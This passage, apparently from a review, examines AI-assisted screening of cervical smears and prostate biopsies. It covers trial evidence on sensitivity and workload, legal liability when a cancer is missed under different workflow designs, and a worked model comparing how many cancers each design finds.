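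Screeners made each reading without knowing the result of the other, and doctors acted on the worse result, so no woman depended on the automated reading alone. Women with high-grade changes went on to colposcopy, a close examination of the cervix. Those with low-grade changes did so if they also tested positive for human papillomavirus (HPV), the virus that causes nearly all cervical cancer. The trial could therefore count biopsy-confirmed precancers, whereas PRISMATIC had relied on experts' opinions of the smears.

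The main outcome was the relative sensitivity for high-grade disease, meaning grade 2 or worse on a scale of precancerous changes that runs from 1 to 3:

relative sensitivity = women with confirmed disease detected by assisted reading / women with confirmed disease detected by manual reading

Screeners detected 8% fewer cases with automation than without it (ratio 0.92, 95% confidence interval 0.85 to 0.95). For grade 3 or worse, they detected 5% fewer. Neither figure includes disease that both readings missed. Specificity was higher with automation by a factor of 1.006, which the researchers considered clinically unimportant.

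An 8% loss amounts to about one missed case per 1,000 women screened. England screened about 3.6 million women in 2008–9. At that scale, automation would have left about 4,000 more women a year with undetected high-grade disease, although the next routine smear might have caught many of these cases.

In most of the missed cases, the system had taken the screener to the abnormal cells, but the screener had not recognised them as abnormal. Utrecht's pathologists likewise passed over several correct outlines. With only ten or 22 fields to look at, a screener may have too little context to judge a few doubtful cells, or may move through the fields too quickly. The trial did not establish which. Screeners generally found assisted reading more monotonous and preferred to read by hand.

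With automation, screeners could read an estimated 60 to 80% more slides a day, but the cost of the equipment offset most of the saving. The cost per detected case of high-grade disease was £2,892 with automation and £2,838 without it. The researchers recommended against automation-assisted reading, but said they would reconsider if new evidence resolved the concerns about sensitivity and showed a clear improvement in cost-effectiveness.

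They were much more positive about the slides that FocalPoint had marked for no further review, which made up 22% of the slides it processed but contained only 3.1% of the detected high-grade disease. At the trial's rate of about 15 cases per 1,000 women, roughly one in 500 of these slides would have come from a woman with high-grade disease. So the software was better at excluding normal slides from review than at helping screeners with the rest.

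### Galleries of selected cells

Newer systems show the selected cells on a computer screen. Hologic's Genius system, which the FDA authorised in 2024, scans the slide and uses a neural network to fill a gallery with five rows of six images. The first four rows give priority to abnormal cells, and the last shows any infectious organisms. The screener can call up six more images in each row and move around the whole-slide image.

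The FDA requires users to review the entire gallery, and to examine the glass slide if they are still unsure. The FDA is less clear about how much of the whole-slide image they should view when the gallery looks normal. Hologic's *Genius® Cervical AI* advertises that reviewers can reach an interpretation "using only the AI-generated gallery of images". Each case counts as half a slide towards the legal workload limit, so a screener may read up to 200 cases a day, or one every 144 seconds over eight hours without a break.

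In the study behind the authorisation, teams of a screener and a pathologist at four laboratories read 1,994 slides with a microscope alone, then with the ThinPrep Imaging System, and finally with Genius, with at least two weeks between readings. A separate panel determined the correct answers from the slides.

| Changes of at least this severity | Sensitivity: microscope alone | Sensitivity: ThinPrep Imaging System | Sensitivity: Genius | Specificity: microscope alone | Specificity: ThinPrep Imaging System | Specificity: Genius |
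|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atypical cells of uncertain significance | 90.1% | 91.6% | 91.7% | 92.2% | 92.6% | 91.0% |
| Low-grade changes | 84.7% | 87.7% | 89.1% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 91.7% |
| High-grade changes | 74.0% | 77.9% | 81.5% | 97.2% | 96.6% | 94.8% |

For high-grade changes, Genius raised sensitivity by 7.5 percentage points compared with the microscope alone, a statistically significant gain. But almost all of the gain came from one laboratory, where sensitivity rose from 54.4% to 83.8%. At another it fell from 87.4% to 77.5%. In the three laboratories other than the one with the large gain, combined sensitivity was 80.1% with the microscope and 80.7% with Genius. The system evidently helped readers who had been missing a lot of disease, but it may have lowered the sensitivity of some readers who had been missing less.

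All the teams also used Genius last, so they may have benefited from practice or remembering some of the slides. The results for cancer do not suggest an advantage. Sensitivity was 66.7% both with Genius and with the microscope alone. Readers called cancer slides negative in 4 of 96 readings with Genius and 1 of 96 without it, but these numbers are too small to show a real difference.

*Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology*, a 2026 review, cites a more favourable validation on 890 Pap tests, in which sensitivity for atypical cells or worse was 98.2 to 100%. That study accepted the answer given by at least two of three pathologists. A majority can correct one reader's mistake, so the figure probably overstates a single reader's sensitivity.

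### Genius in routine work

A large laboratory in Dallas has since published two studies of Genius, both co-written by Hologic employees. The first, *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy* (Murphy, Weatherhead and colleagues, 2025), compared Genius with the ThinPrep Imaging System on 1,500 consecutive cases. Half the cases went through one system first and half through the other, which is fairer than the order in the FDA study. The average reading time fell from 138 to 70 seconds per case.

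Of the 87 smears originally reported as abnormal, readers called 74 abnormal again with Genius and 66 with the older system, a difference that was not statistically significant. They also called more of the other smears abnormal with Genius, and the total share of abnormal results was 10.0%, compared with 6.3% with the older system. Before the study, Murphy and colleagues had defined an increase of more than two percentage points as clinically meaningful. The increase was nearly four points, which fits poorly with their conclusion that Genius does not compromise accuracy. Some of the extra abnormal results may have been correct, because the original reports were not an independent standard.

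The second study, *Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time* (Weatherhead, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), covers routine use. It analysed 512,177 cases from before and after the laboratory introduced Genius in August 2024. The average number of cases per screener per day rose from 74.5 to 94.7. Among eight screeners with steady workloads, four experienced ones increased their output by 5 to 17%, while the other four roughly doubled theirs. The experienced four were already fast and had other duties, and the others might also have become faster with practice. Negative reports went out about 14 hours sooner on average.

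Part of the work moved from screeners to pathologists, whose reviews rose from 106 to 145 a day. This matters in a department where pathologists are scarcer than screeners. The share of cases with abnormal results rose from 4.9% to 6.4%, and nearly three quarters of that increase was atypical cells of uncertain significance. The share with suspected high-grade changes or worse rose only slightly, from 0.51% to 0.57%. Weatherhead and colleagues interpret the rise in abnormal results as a sign of better detection. It could equally reflect more false alarms, and they cannot tell which because they compared only the smear diagnoses, not the results of later biopsies.

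The laboratory still rescreens negative cases by hand, reading the whole glass slide under a microscope. This reverses the arrangement of the 1990s, when people read first and a machine checked their work. It also adds an independent look at the cells the algorithm did not choose, which preselection otherwise lacks. A laboratory could count how many abnormal cells its rescreeners find outside the gallery and how many inside it, to learn whether the software or the screener tends to miss them.

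Others want to exclude the least suspicious smears from human reading, as FocalPoint allowed. *The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening*, a study of 0.7 million women in China, found that people confirmed more than 99% of the results that an algorithm had called normal, and concluded that the software could exclude most normal smears. The figure is less impressive than it looks, because if 95% of smears are normal, people would confirm 95% of "normal" labels assigned at random. A better measure is the share of all high-grade disease found among the excluded smears, which MAVARIC reported for FocalPoint.

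### From smears to biopsies

Smears and biopsies differ most in how often they contain disease. In MAVARIC, about 1.5% of women had high-grade disease, whereas most patients in the Utrecht prostate trial had cancer. Suppose cancer were present on 20% of biopsy slides, and an algorithm excluded benign slides and missed cancers at the same rates as FocalPoint. About one in 30 of the unread slides would contain cancer, instead of one in 500. FocalPoint's good record therefore does not justify leaving biopsies unread, even with equally accurate software. The software would also save less time on biopsies than on smears, because the pathologist has to grade and measure every cancer, whoever finds it.

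An abnormality missed in a smear is also easier to catch later than one missed in a biopsy. During MAVARIC, England invited women aged 25 to 49 for another test every three years and those aged 50 to 64 every five, and high-grade changes often take years to become cancer. A biopsy usually follows a specific suspicion, and a benign result may end the investigation. A screening programme can therefore accept a small loss of sensitivity in each test more readily than a laboratory reading biopsies can.

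Smears and biopsies also differ in who reads them. Preselection for smears mainly replaces a screener's search, and a pathologist still judges most of what the screener finds. With biopsies, a single pathologist usually both searches and judges. A pathologist may be better than a screener at recognising a few abnormal cells in a selected field, but may also trust a quick negative reading more. MAVARIC cannot show which effect would be larger.

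The software's age only partly limits the comparison, because most of MAVARIC's losses occurred after the system had selected the right field. According to *AI in Cervical Cancer Cytology Diagnostics*, a 2025 review, FocalPoint and the ThinPrep Imaging System used rule-based image analysis, not deep learning, which current tissue algorithms use. Modern software would probably select better fields, but better selection alone would not have prevented those losses.

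PAPNET and AutoPap both began as checks on human readers and ended up as ways to shorten the first reading, because rechecking cost money and found little. Second reading of biopsies in Seoul also found few missed cancers. A laboratory that buys software as a second reader may come under the same economic pressure to use it to save time.

Cervical screening is becoming a closer model for tissue diagnosis. *Cost‐Effectiveness of Computer‐Assisted Cytology in a Primary hrHPV‐Based Cervical Cancer Screening Programme* (Olthof, Kaljouw and colleagues, 2024) describes the Dutch programme, which tests for HPV first and then uses cytology to decide which HPV-positive women need further examination. As a result, a far larger share of the slides that reach the screener are abnormal. By the American workload formula, preselection saves less work on such slides. Errors also become more common among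 the smears that the software classifies as normal.

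## Who is accountable for an error under each design

Suppose a man has a twelve-core prostate biopsy, and one core contains a focus of cancer half a millimetre across. The pathologist reports the biopsy as benign. Two years later the cancer has spread, and a colleague who rereads the slides finds the focus. The harm is the same however the laboratory used its algorithm, but the design affects what evidence remains and who has to explain the missed cancer.

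If the man sues the pathologist or the laboratory for negligence, he generally has to show that they took less care than a competent professional would have, and that this harmed him. The missed cancer does not prove negligence by itself, because careful pathologists also miss some cancers. If he sues the manufacturer, he would usually argue that the software was defective. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a systematic review, notes that liability may be spread across clinicians, developers, manufacturers and health-care organisations, and that causation is hard to establish when nobody can see how an algorithm reached a wrong answer.

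No court appears to have published a ruling on a pathologist's use of AI, but that doesn't mean the legal risk is low. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* points out that most malpractice cases settle out of court and off the public record, and the others take years. Lawsuits also lag behind technology. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites figures by Leonard Berlin showing that the first lawsuit came more than ten years after ultrasound was introduced, eight years after CT and four years after MRI. Paige Prostate reached the US market in 2021, so at those intervals the first lawsuit over such a product could already be under way or could be years off.

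### What the rules require

In the United States, the device rules apply mainly to the manufacturer. The eCFR's *§ 864.3750 Software algorithm device to assist users in digital pathology* covers the class that includes Paige Prostate and Galen Second Read. The label must describe the software as an adjunct, tell users to combine it with a complete standard-of-care evaluation of the whole-slide image, and describe the situations in which the software may fail, such as poor image quality. A pathologist who only glances at a slide the software left unmarked is therefore departing from the label, and a patient's lawyer would presumably cite that in a lawsuit.

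The same regulation requires manufacturers to test how readers perform with and without the software, but not to compare showing the results at different times. A laboratory that shows results from the start can't rely on the manufacturer's study to defend that choice if the manufacturer tested the software with results initially hidden.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias and can disregard or override the output. Diagnostic software is high-risk if EU device law requires an independent body to assess it before sale, as it generally does for software that detects cancer. The article does not specify when the result should appear, so a manufacturer might try to comply by hiding it until the pathologist has made a first assessment, or merely by adding a warning and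 some training.

These duties do not apply yet. The 2026 Omnibus, a law that amends the AI Act, postponed them. For AI in products already covered by their own EU safety legislation, including diagnostic devices, the start date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The new EU Product Liability Directive applies much sooner, to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software as a product. An injured patient must prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, they can also presume a defect or a causal link that the patient has shown to be likely. The manufacturer cannot pay the patient less because a pathologist also made a mistake, although national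 law may let it recover a share from the laboratory afterwards. National law still governs the pathologist's own negligence.

Professional bodies assign diagnosis to the pathologist and software testing to the laboratory. In February 2026, the College of American Pathologists (CAP) told a US House subcommittee, "AI tools make predictions. Pathologists make diagnoses" (CAP Today, *Pathology and AI*, 2026). In Britain, the Royal College of Pathologists calls AI "relatively unproven" in health care and considers oversight by pathologists critical at this stage (*House of Lords Science & Technology Committee consultation*, 2026). Fletcher's *Pathologists' guide to artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that the Australasian college has published guidelines with a checklist for AI tools.

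A laboratory also cannot rely on a regulator's approval alone. CAP Today's *Working out AI validation and implementation* says American laboratories must fully validate a tool even if the FDA has authorised it. The British college cites a review of 26 approved pathology products, only half of which had publicly available evidence of clinical validation.

The Digital Pathology Association's *Recommendation Statement for the Validation, Implementation, and Clinical Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Silberman, Parwani and colleagues, 2026) advises laboratories to validate the scanner and the algorithm separately, assess accuracy in real-world settings and clearly describe the limits on an algorithm's use. Interviewed by Allerton (2026) for *Is Your Pathology AI Really Ready?*, Silberman adds that laboratories should use AI tools only for their intended purpose. He says clinicians may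 go beyond the validated use, so institutional safeguards and clear governance are essential.

None of this guidance is law, but expert witnesses would probably draw on it to explain what a careful laboratory does. Its emphasis on the pathologist's final authority can also work against the pathologist. Deman and colleagues argue that the risk from algorithmic errors in their Antwerp laboratory is limited because the unaltered slide stays accessible and the pathologist has the last word. These safeguards do limit the risk, but relying on them makes the pathologist alone answer for errors that the choice of display may have made more likely. Bani treats reliability as a property of the human and the software together, and notes that timing, interface and escalation rules can determine whether AI reduces or amplifies error. On that view, whoever chose the timing, which in most laboratories will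 be the management, should share responsibility for its effects.

### The pathologist never ran the tool

With on-demand use, a pathologist who misses a focus of cancer without consulting the AI is accountable for the error, as they would have been before AI. The patient's lawyer may find only the slide, the benign report and perhaps a usage log with no request for the case. The lawyer might also argue that the pathologist neglected a tool that was one click away.

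The argument that a pathologist was negligent for not running on-demand software looks weak at present. The software is labeled as an adjunct, so a pathologist can carry out a complete evaluation without it, and few laboratories have such tools. The argument would become stronger if most competent pathologists ran the software on every apparently benign biopsy, because courts usually measure care against what other professionals do. A pathologist's own habits could matter too. If the log shows that they ran the tool on nine out of ten benign biopsies that month but not on the disputed one, they will have to explain why.

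The laboratory might have to say whether it had a policy on using the tool. If it left the decision entirely to individuals, it would have to defend that choice. If it required the tool on all benign biopsies but nobody checked that the rule was followed, the man could cite the rule as evidence against the laboratory. The manufacturer bears little responsibility, since the software produced no result.

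Even if the record contains no AI result, it may be possible to find out later what the software would have found. According to Innolitics, the FDA describes Galen Second Read's networks as deterministic, so the same version should give the same output for the same image. If the laboratory has kept the scan, an expert for the patient could run a tool of this kind years later and show the court a bright red patch over the focus. This would show what the pathologist could have learned by using the tool, but it would not show that a careful pathologist would have used it.

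### The software showed nothing and the pathologist agreed

Here the laboratory's record contains an AI result that is not suspicious and a benign report. The pathologist could argue that the computer found nothing either, but this defence is weak because, under the product label, the pathologist had to evaluate the whole slide regardless of the AI result. Viewing software like Utrecht's could weaken the defence further or strengthen it. It might show that the pathologist spent ten seconds on the slide and never zoomed in, or that they examined the area at high magnification and judged it benign.

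The timing of the result matters most for the claim against the manufacturer, because the patient has to show that the software's miss contributed to the harm. With visible results, he can argue that the missing mark led the pathologist to skim the slide, but there is no record of what the pathologist would have decided alone. With hidden results and a locked first answer, the record shows that the pathologist called the slide benign before seeing the output. The software did not cause that first mistake, though it could still have made the pathologist surer of it or failed to give the warning that would have corrected it. The locked answer therefore helps the manufacturer's defense and leaves the pathologist more exposed to liability.

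The man would also have to show that the software was defective. One missed cancer is weak evidence of that, since the published sensitivity of these products is below 100%. His case would be much stronger if the software missed cancers of this kind far more often than the manufacturer had disclosed, or failed on a type of image that the label did not mention.

The laboratory may have caused the software's miss. Galen Second Read is cleared for images from one model of scanner, and Allerton reports that many hospitals use AI tools without confirming that the tools have been validated for their scanners. *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology*, a recent review, advises laboratories to monitor how their models perform after a change of scanner, stain or software. According to the FDA's summary of Galen Second Read, the user must also ensure that every slide of a case is uploaded. If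 the core with the cancer was never uploaded, the software could not flag it, and a hurried pathologist could mistake the lack of a flag for a clean result. The laboratory would have to explain such failures and any decision to stop staining negative cases because it trusted the algorithm.

### The pathologist dismissed the flag

The most uncomfortable case for the pathologist is one where the software marked the right spot on the right slide and the pathologist looked at it but still reported the case as benign. Berlin, as quoted in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, observed that once someone has pointed out an abnormality so that jurors can see it for themselves, it is hard to persuade them to excuse the specialist who missed it. Normally an expert points it out years later, with hindsight, but a heatmap does so before the pathologist makes the mistake.

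Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested how lay people judge such a case. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes their first experiment. More than 1,300 people acted as jurors in hypothetical lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed either bleeding in the brain or an abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five versions, which differed in whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether jurors learned the AI's error rate. These are the reported results for the brain bleed:

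| What jurors read about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and jurors learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

Support for the defence was almost 20 percentage points lower when the radiologist had rejected a correct AI flag than when no AI was used. The AI's agreement with the radiologist helped the defence much less, if at all, since the difference between 56% and 50% could easily be due to chance with at most about 270 people per version. Information about the error rate made a larger difference, presumably because it reminded jurors that such misses happen. Bernstein suspects that people tend to think of AI as magic that gets everything right.

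When a pathologist has dismissed a flag, the relevant error rate is how often the AI raises false alarms, but Brown University gives no percentage for jurors who learned that rate. Ibex submitted to the FDA a study of cases called benign, in which 86% of the flagged slides turned out to be benign. A jury that knew this would probably find it easier to understand why a pathologist had dismissed a flag.

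In the later experiment, which Penn State describes, researchers randomly assigned 282 people to read one of two versions of the brain-bleed case. In one, the AI flagged the scan and the radiologist then reviewed it once. In the other, the radiologist read the scan without the AI, received the flag and read the scan again. In both versions, the radiologist missed the bleed. Nearly 75% of the participants who read about the single review thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care, compared with 53% of those who read about the double review.

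If the groups were about equal in size, the true difference is probably between 11 and 33 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The single review corresponds to preprocessing with visible results, and the double review corresponds to hidden results or a second reader. Reading first appears to remove most of the extra blame for rejecting a correct flag, since 53% is close to the 56% in the version of the first experiment without AI. However, the radiologist in the double review also looked at the scan twice, so participants may have rewarded the extra effort rather than the independent first opinion. The researchers did not study participants' reasons. A pathologist who sees the flag first, examines the slide and returns to it an hour later might get the same credit.

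Both experiments measured lay judgement, not court outcomes. Participants read a short description, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses from both sides and deliberate with each other. In England and much of continental Europe, judges decide negligence claims. The cases also involved radiologists rather than pathologists. Brian Sheppard, a law professor and one of the researchers, thinks the results can still help people decide whether to settle a claim or which workflow to adopt. That seems right for American laboratories, because a lawyer negotiating a settlement has to guess what a jury would do. Neither experiment included a radiologist who had an AI tool but did not use it, so the results do not show how lay people would judge a pathologist who did the same.

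A dismissed flag can leave little record. Under the workflow in the FDA's summary of Galen Second Read, a pathologist who rejects the result does not have to take any further action. Two years later, the laboratory might be able to show that the software raised a flag and that the diagnosis stayed the same, but not whether the pathologist studied the marked glands or never opened the slide. A note written at the time, such as "small crowded glands with a visible basal layer", would be a much better defence than the pathologist's memory.

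The laboratory could have to explain why it let one person overrule the alert alone, when it could have required a stain or a colleague's opinion for flags above a certain score. The manufacturer is hard to blame, because its software found the cancer. The patient might argue that constant false alarms had led the pathologist to ignore its alerts, but if the manufacturer had published the false-alarm rate, the laboratory knew the rate when it bought the software.

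### The flag arrived after sign-out

If the software checks cases after the report has gone out, the pathologist may miss a cancer and the laboratory may then be slow to act on the software's flag. The record will usually contain times for both failures, because the reporting system logs the sign-out and the software logs its result.

If a pathologist reviews the flag the next day and amends the report before anyone has acted on it, the man suffers little or no harm and has little to sue over. But at the Seegene laboratory in Seoul, about 1,700 disagreements apparently got no second look. If one of them had concerned a missed cancer, the laboratory would have had a warning on file that no one had read. A lack of staff would be a weak defense, since the laboratory had chosen to install the check. A stronger defense would be a written rule, adopted in advance, specifying which disagreements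 pathologists would review, how soon, and why the others could wait.

The pathologist who signed the report remains answerable for the first reading. They may also be answerable for the delay, depending on whether the flag went to them, to a colleague or to a shared list that nobody was responsible for. The manufacturer's responsibility would also be in question if the flag failed to reach the laboratory, or if its instructions left users unsure what to do with the flag.

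A flag can also come too late to help, for example when a laboratory runs new software over its archive. The laboratory then knows of a probable error that the patient may not know about. In England, health-care providers have a statutory duty of candour, which requires them to tell patients about incidents that caused significant harm. A laboratory should therefore decide who will review the flags and who will contact the patients before it searches its archive.

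### Whether to log first opinions and overrides

Laboratories have good professional reasons to log first opinions and overrides where the design allows it. A record of overrides, which Bani recommends, lets the laboratory audit its disagreements and improve. If it stores only final reports, it cannot tell whether a pathologist is ignoring correct flags or rejecting false ones. The Royal College of Pathologists and the Royal College of Radiologists have asked for professional standards for regular audits of AI tools. *CAP Error Reduction* (2026) summarises a new guideline by Dintzis, Evans and colleagues, which calls for pathology groups to conduct structured, documented and timely case reviews to detect disagreements and reduce interpretive errors.

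The objection is that the same log becomes evidence in a lawsuit. The man's lawyer could see from it that the software marked the cancer at 10.42 and that the pathologist clicked "reject" at 10.43. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, says, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He thinks this discourages radiologists from disagreeing at all, which leads to needless tests and anxiety for patients. In pathology, the result would often be an extra stain and, in the worst case, a false diagnosis of cancer.

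Fear of blame could also make the log less reliable. A pathologist who knows that a lawyer may later read their first answers has a reason to enter "defer" instead of "no cancer". The laboratory would then order more stains and learn less about how its pathologists read slides.

Still, the case for keeping the log is stronger. Without it, a court hears only about the dismissal that proved wrong. If a pathologist rejected 200 flags in a year and follow-up showed that 196 of them were false, the log would let the court weigh the missed cancer against those correct rejections. Bernstein's first experiment suggests that error rates do influence lay people. Not keeping a log is also poor protection if an expert can rerun the software on the stored scan, because the flag would be found anyway and the pathologist would have no evidence of having considered the area carefully.

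The law may settle part of the dispute. Many US states shield a hospital's quality-review files from use in lawsuits, but generally not the records of ordinary patient care. An override in the patient's file would probably not be protected, though a committee's later discussion of it might be. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply to diagnostic devices, European laboratories will also have to keep the logs the software generates automatically for at least six months. Six months would be too short in a case like the man's, where two years passed before anyone reread the slides. A laboratory that wants the record for its defence will have to keep it for as long as a patient can bring a claim.

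## The three designs compared on the same thousand biopsies

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the three designs in tissue pathology using the same algorithm and the same cases. Browning and colleagues came closest, because the English hospitals used Paige Prostate first with hidden results and later with visible ones. But the two stages covered different patients, and the researchers compared the visible stage with the period before AI. The mix of diagnoses did not change significantly between those periods at any hospital, which rules out a large shift but not a small one. At the hospital with the most cases, 76.2% of biopsies showed cancer before AI and 76.5% with visible results. With about 300 cases in each period, chance could hide a change of several points, and a design that found 14 more cancers in 1,000 biopsies would raise the share by only 1.4 points.

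NICE's *Clinical and technical evidence* describes a 2021 study in which Perincheri and colleagues considered using Paige Prostate either as a second reader or to pick out negative cores that no pathologist would then review. The latter use does not match any of the three designs.

The question was still open in July 2026. In *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, Saraf, Teng and colleagues (2026) tested a prostate algorithm on 150 slides and suggested that it could serve as a first-read screening tool, a second-read safety check, a triage tool or a quality check. They did not try to determine which was best, and no pathologist in the study worked with the algorithm's output. They recommended starting with a second read, mainly because the algorithm graded 47 of 109 cancers too high and only 5 too low.

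Radiologists have made the comparison more often. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, cites several studies of computer-aided detection in which showing the marks from the start took less time than a second read and gave slightly worse results. It adds that the evidence on lung nodules is limited and varied.

The following calculation is illustrative and can't replace a trial, but it can show which unknowns matter most. It assumes 1,000 biopsies with one slide each, 400 of them with cancer. Its inputs come from studies of two different products.

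### With a second reader

Let *s* be the pathologist's sensitivity without help, *f* the share of missed cancers that the algorithm flags, and *a* the share of those flags that the pathologist accepts. Then:

sensitivity with a second reader = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *f* × *a*

In Galen Second Read's reader study, *s* was 0.905, and pathologists recovered 36.3% (*f* × *a*) of their misses. The study counted suspicious but inconclusive slides as positive, and the calculation treats them as cancers. Working alone, the pathologists would find 362 of the cancers in the thousand biopsies and miss 38. With the second reader, they would recover 14 of the 38, leaving 24 missed. The confidence interval for the recovery rate gives a range of 11 to 17 recovered cancers.

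If *f* is 0.81, as in the separate study of cases called benign, the pathologists would have rejected a correct flag on 17 of those 24. They would also wrongly suspect cancer in 72 benign biopsies, 19 more than without the software.

Preprocessing with hidden results follows the same formula, except that pathologists can also withdraw a suspicion after seeing the output.

### On demand

On-demand use multiplies the second reader's gain by *u*, the share of would-be misses on which the pathologist asks:

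gain = (1 − *s*) × *u* × *f* × *a*

If pathologists ask the AI about 5% of the cancers they would otherwise miss, the gain is 0.7 more cancers found instead of 14. If they ask about 50%, the gain is about 7. The true gain could be somewhat larger, because pathologists who ask are already in doubt and may accept a flag more readily than those who thought they had finished.

On-demand use can also lose cancers. A pathologist who rightly suspects cancer may ask the algorithm for confirmation, get a false all-clear and drop the suspicion. Let *v* be the share of correctly suspected cancers on which the pathologist asks, *m* the share of those that the algorithm calls benign, and *r* the share of such answers that the pathologist follows:

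loss = *s* × *v* × *m* × *r*

Suppose pathologists ask the algorithm about 10% of the 362 cancers they have found, it wrongly clears 5.5% of those, and the pathologists accept a quarter of these false all-clears. They would lose 0.5 cancers, almost as many as they gain when *u* is 5%. If the algorithm wrongly clears 20%, because pathologists mostly ask about difficult biopsies, the loss rises to 1.8 and exceeds the gain. These inputs are guesses, but *v* may well be larger than *u*, since pathologists mostly ask when they are in doubt.

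A second reader of benign cases avoids this loss, but on-demand use can also correct a false suspicion.

### With visible results

When the marks are visible from the start, the pathologist's sensitivity depends on whether the algorithm has marked the cancer. Let *d* be the algorithm's own sensitivity, *q*1 the share of marked cancers that the pathologist reports and *q*0 the share of unmarked ones:

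sensitivity with visible results = *d* × *q*1 + (1 − *d*) × *q*0

Innolitics gives a *d* of 0.945 for Paige Prostate, so the algorithm would mark 378 of the 400 cancers and leave 22 unmarked. None of the prostate studies reports *q*1 or *q*0, so both have to be assumed.

If pathologists report 97% of the marked cancers, they find 367. To match the second reader's total of 376, they also have to find 9 of the 22 unmarked cancers, a *q*0 of about 0.41. If they find more, visible results do better. The uncertainty in the second reader's recovery rate alone could put this break-even point anywhere between 0.27 and 0.57.

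The table shows how the break-even *q*0 varies with the other two inputs. The values of *d* range from the lowest to the highest in three earlier prostate studies that Saraf and colleagues list.

| Algorithm's sensitivity (*d*) | Break-even *q*0 if *q*1 = 0.95 | Break-even *q*0 if *q*1 = 0.97 | Break-even *q*0 if *q*1 = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.901 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| 0.945 | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
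| 0.974 | 0.54 | Visible results always do better | Visible results always do better |

The bottom row makes visible results look better than they should compared with the second reader. The table keeps the second reader's performance fixed, but a better algorithm would presumably also flag more of the pathologists' misses.

The result is far more sensitive to *q*1 than to *q*0. With a *d* of 0.945, changing *q*1 by one percentage point changes the total by 3.8 cancers, the same as changing *q*0 by 17 points. How often pathologists accept correct marks therefore affects the total more than how they read unmarked slides, though the unmarked slides are usually the main concern about visible results.

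### When the pathologist and the algorithm miss the same cancers

If the pathologist's misses and the algorithm's misses were unrelated, *f* would equal *d*. In practice *f* is probably lower, because some cancers are hard for both to detect.

Galen Second Read's figures are weak evidence of such an overlap. In a repeated-scanning test that the FDA (2025) describes, the algorithm correctly flagged 38 of 39 positive slides (97.4%) on each of three scans. In the study of cases called benign, it flagged only 81.0% of positive slides. At face value, these rates mean the pathologist and the algorithm would both miss about 7 of the 400 cancers, compared with 1 if their errors were unrelated. However, the two studies used different slides and the confidence intervals overlap (86.8 to 99.5% and 69.2 to 92.9%), so the true difference could be small.

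The algorithm that Saraf and colleagues tested found all 109 cancers, so it shows no overlap with the cancers pathologists miss. It found two small low-grade foci that most of 11 pathologists had called benign. However, only four of the 109 cancers were in the lowest grade group, which both the algorithm and pathologists are most likely to miss, so the test was unlikely to reveal any overlap.

Eye screening provides clearer evidence. Baek and colleagues recorded the independent conclusions of three specialists and an algorithm about the same photographs. For diabetic retinopathy, 7.8% of the photographs were positive and each specialist called 7.0 to 7.6% positive, so any two specialists must have agreed on most of the diseased eyes. But of the 37 positive photographs the algorithm missed, both specialists in a pair recognised the disease in only 17 to 20, depending on the pair. For age-related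 macular degeneration, which the specialists often disagreed about, both recognised it in 2 to 20 of the 67 the algorithm missed. The specialists were much less likely to share the algorithm's false alarms than its misses. Each pair overruled 90 to 97% of the false alarms for diabetic retinopathy and 64 to 94% for macular degeneration. If prostate biopsies are similar, a human check will remove an algorithm's false alarms much more reliably than it will find the cancers the algorithm missed.

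Overlap reduces the benefit of a second reader. If *f* were 0.974 and pathologists accepted the same share of flags, they would recover 17 of their 38 misses instead of 14.

With visible results, overlap makes the unmarked cancers harder to find even for a pathologist who searches as carefully as before. For such a pathologist:

*q*0 = 1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *f*) / (1 − *d*)

If the errors were unrelated, *q*0 would equal *s*, and the pathologist would find 20 of the 22 unmarked cancers. With an *f* of 0.81, *q*0 is 0.67, and the pathologist finds only 15. The break-even value of 0.41 therefore allows less careless searching than it seems to. Pathologists who report 97% of marked cancers could overlook about 6 of those 15 before a second reader did better.

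The same inputs show what a *q*1 of 0.97 would require. Without help, the pathologists would find 347 of the 378 marked cancers and miss 31. In the Galen Second Read study, pathologists accepted about 45% of correct flags on cancers they had missed. At that rate, visible marks would bring the total to 361, or a *q*1 of 0.955. If the pathologists also found 15 of the unmarked cancers, they would reach 376, the same total as with the second reader. If pathologists search as carefully and accept as many correct flags in both designs, the timing of the flags cannot change the total.

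With visible results, pathologists therefore find more cancers only if they accept correct marks more readily when they see them early, and if this outweighs any loss from a less careful search. A *q*1 of 0.97 means that they accept about 63% of the marks on cancers they would otherwise miss, instead of 45%. Fogliato and colleagues' experiment with dog X-rays supports the direction of that change but does not show whether the effect on biopsies would be large enough.

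The table applies these assumptions to the 400 cancers. The two on-demand rows include the loss of 0.5 cancers from false all-clears.

| Design and assumptions | Cancers found | Cancers missed |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 362 | 38 |
| On demand, pathologists ask about 5% of would-be misses | 362 | 38 |
| On demand, pathologists ask about 50% of would-be misses | 368 | 32 |
| Second reader | 376 | 24 |
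| Visible results, 63% of marks on would-be misses accepted, careful search | 381 | 19 |
| Visible results, 63% accepted, only 5 of 22 unmarked cancers found | 372 | 28 |
| Visible results, 45% accepted, only 5 of 22 unmarked cancers found | 366 | 34 |

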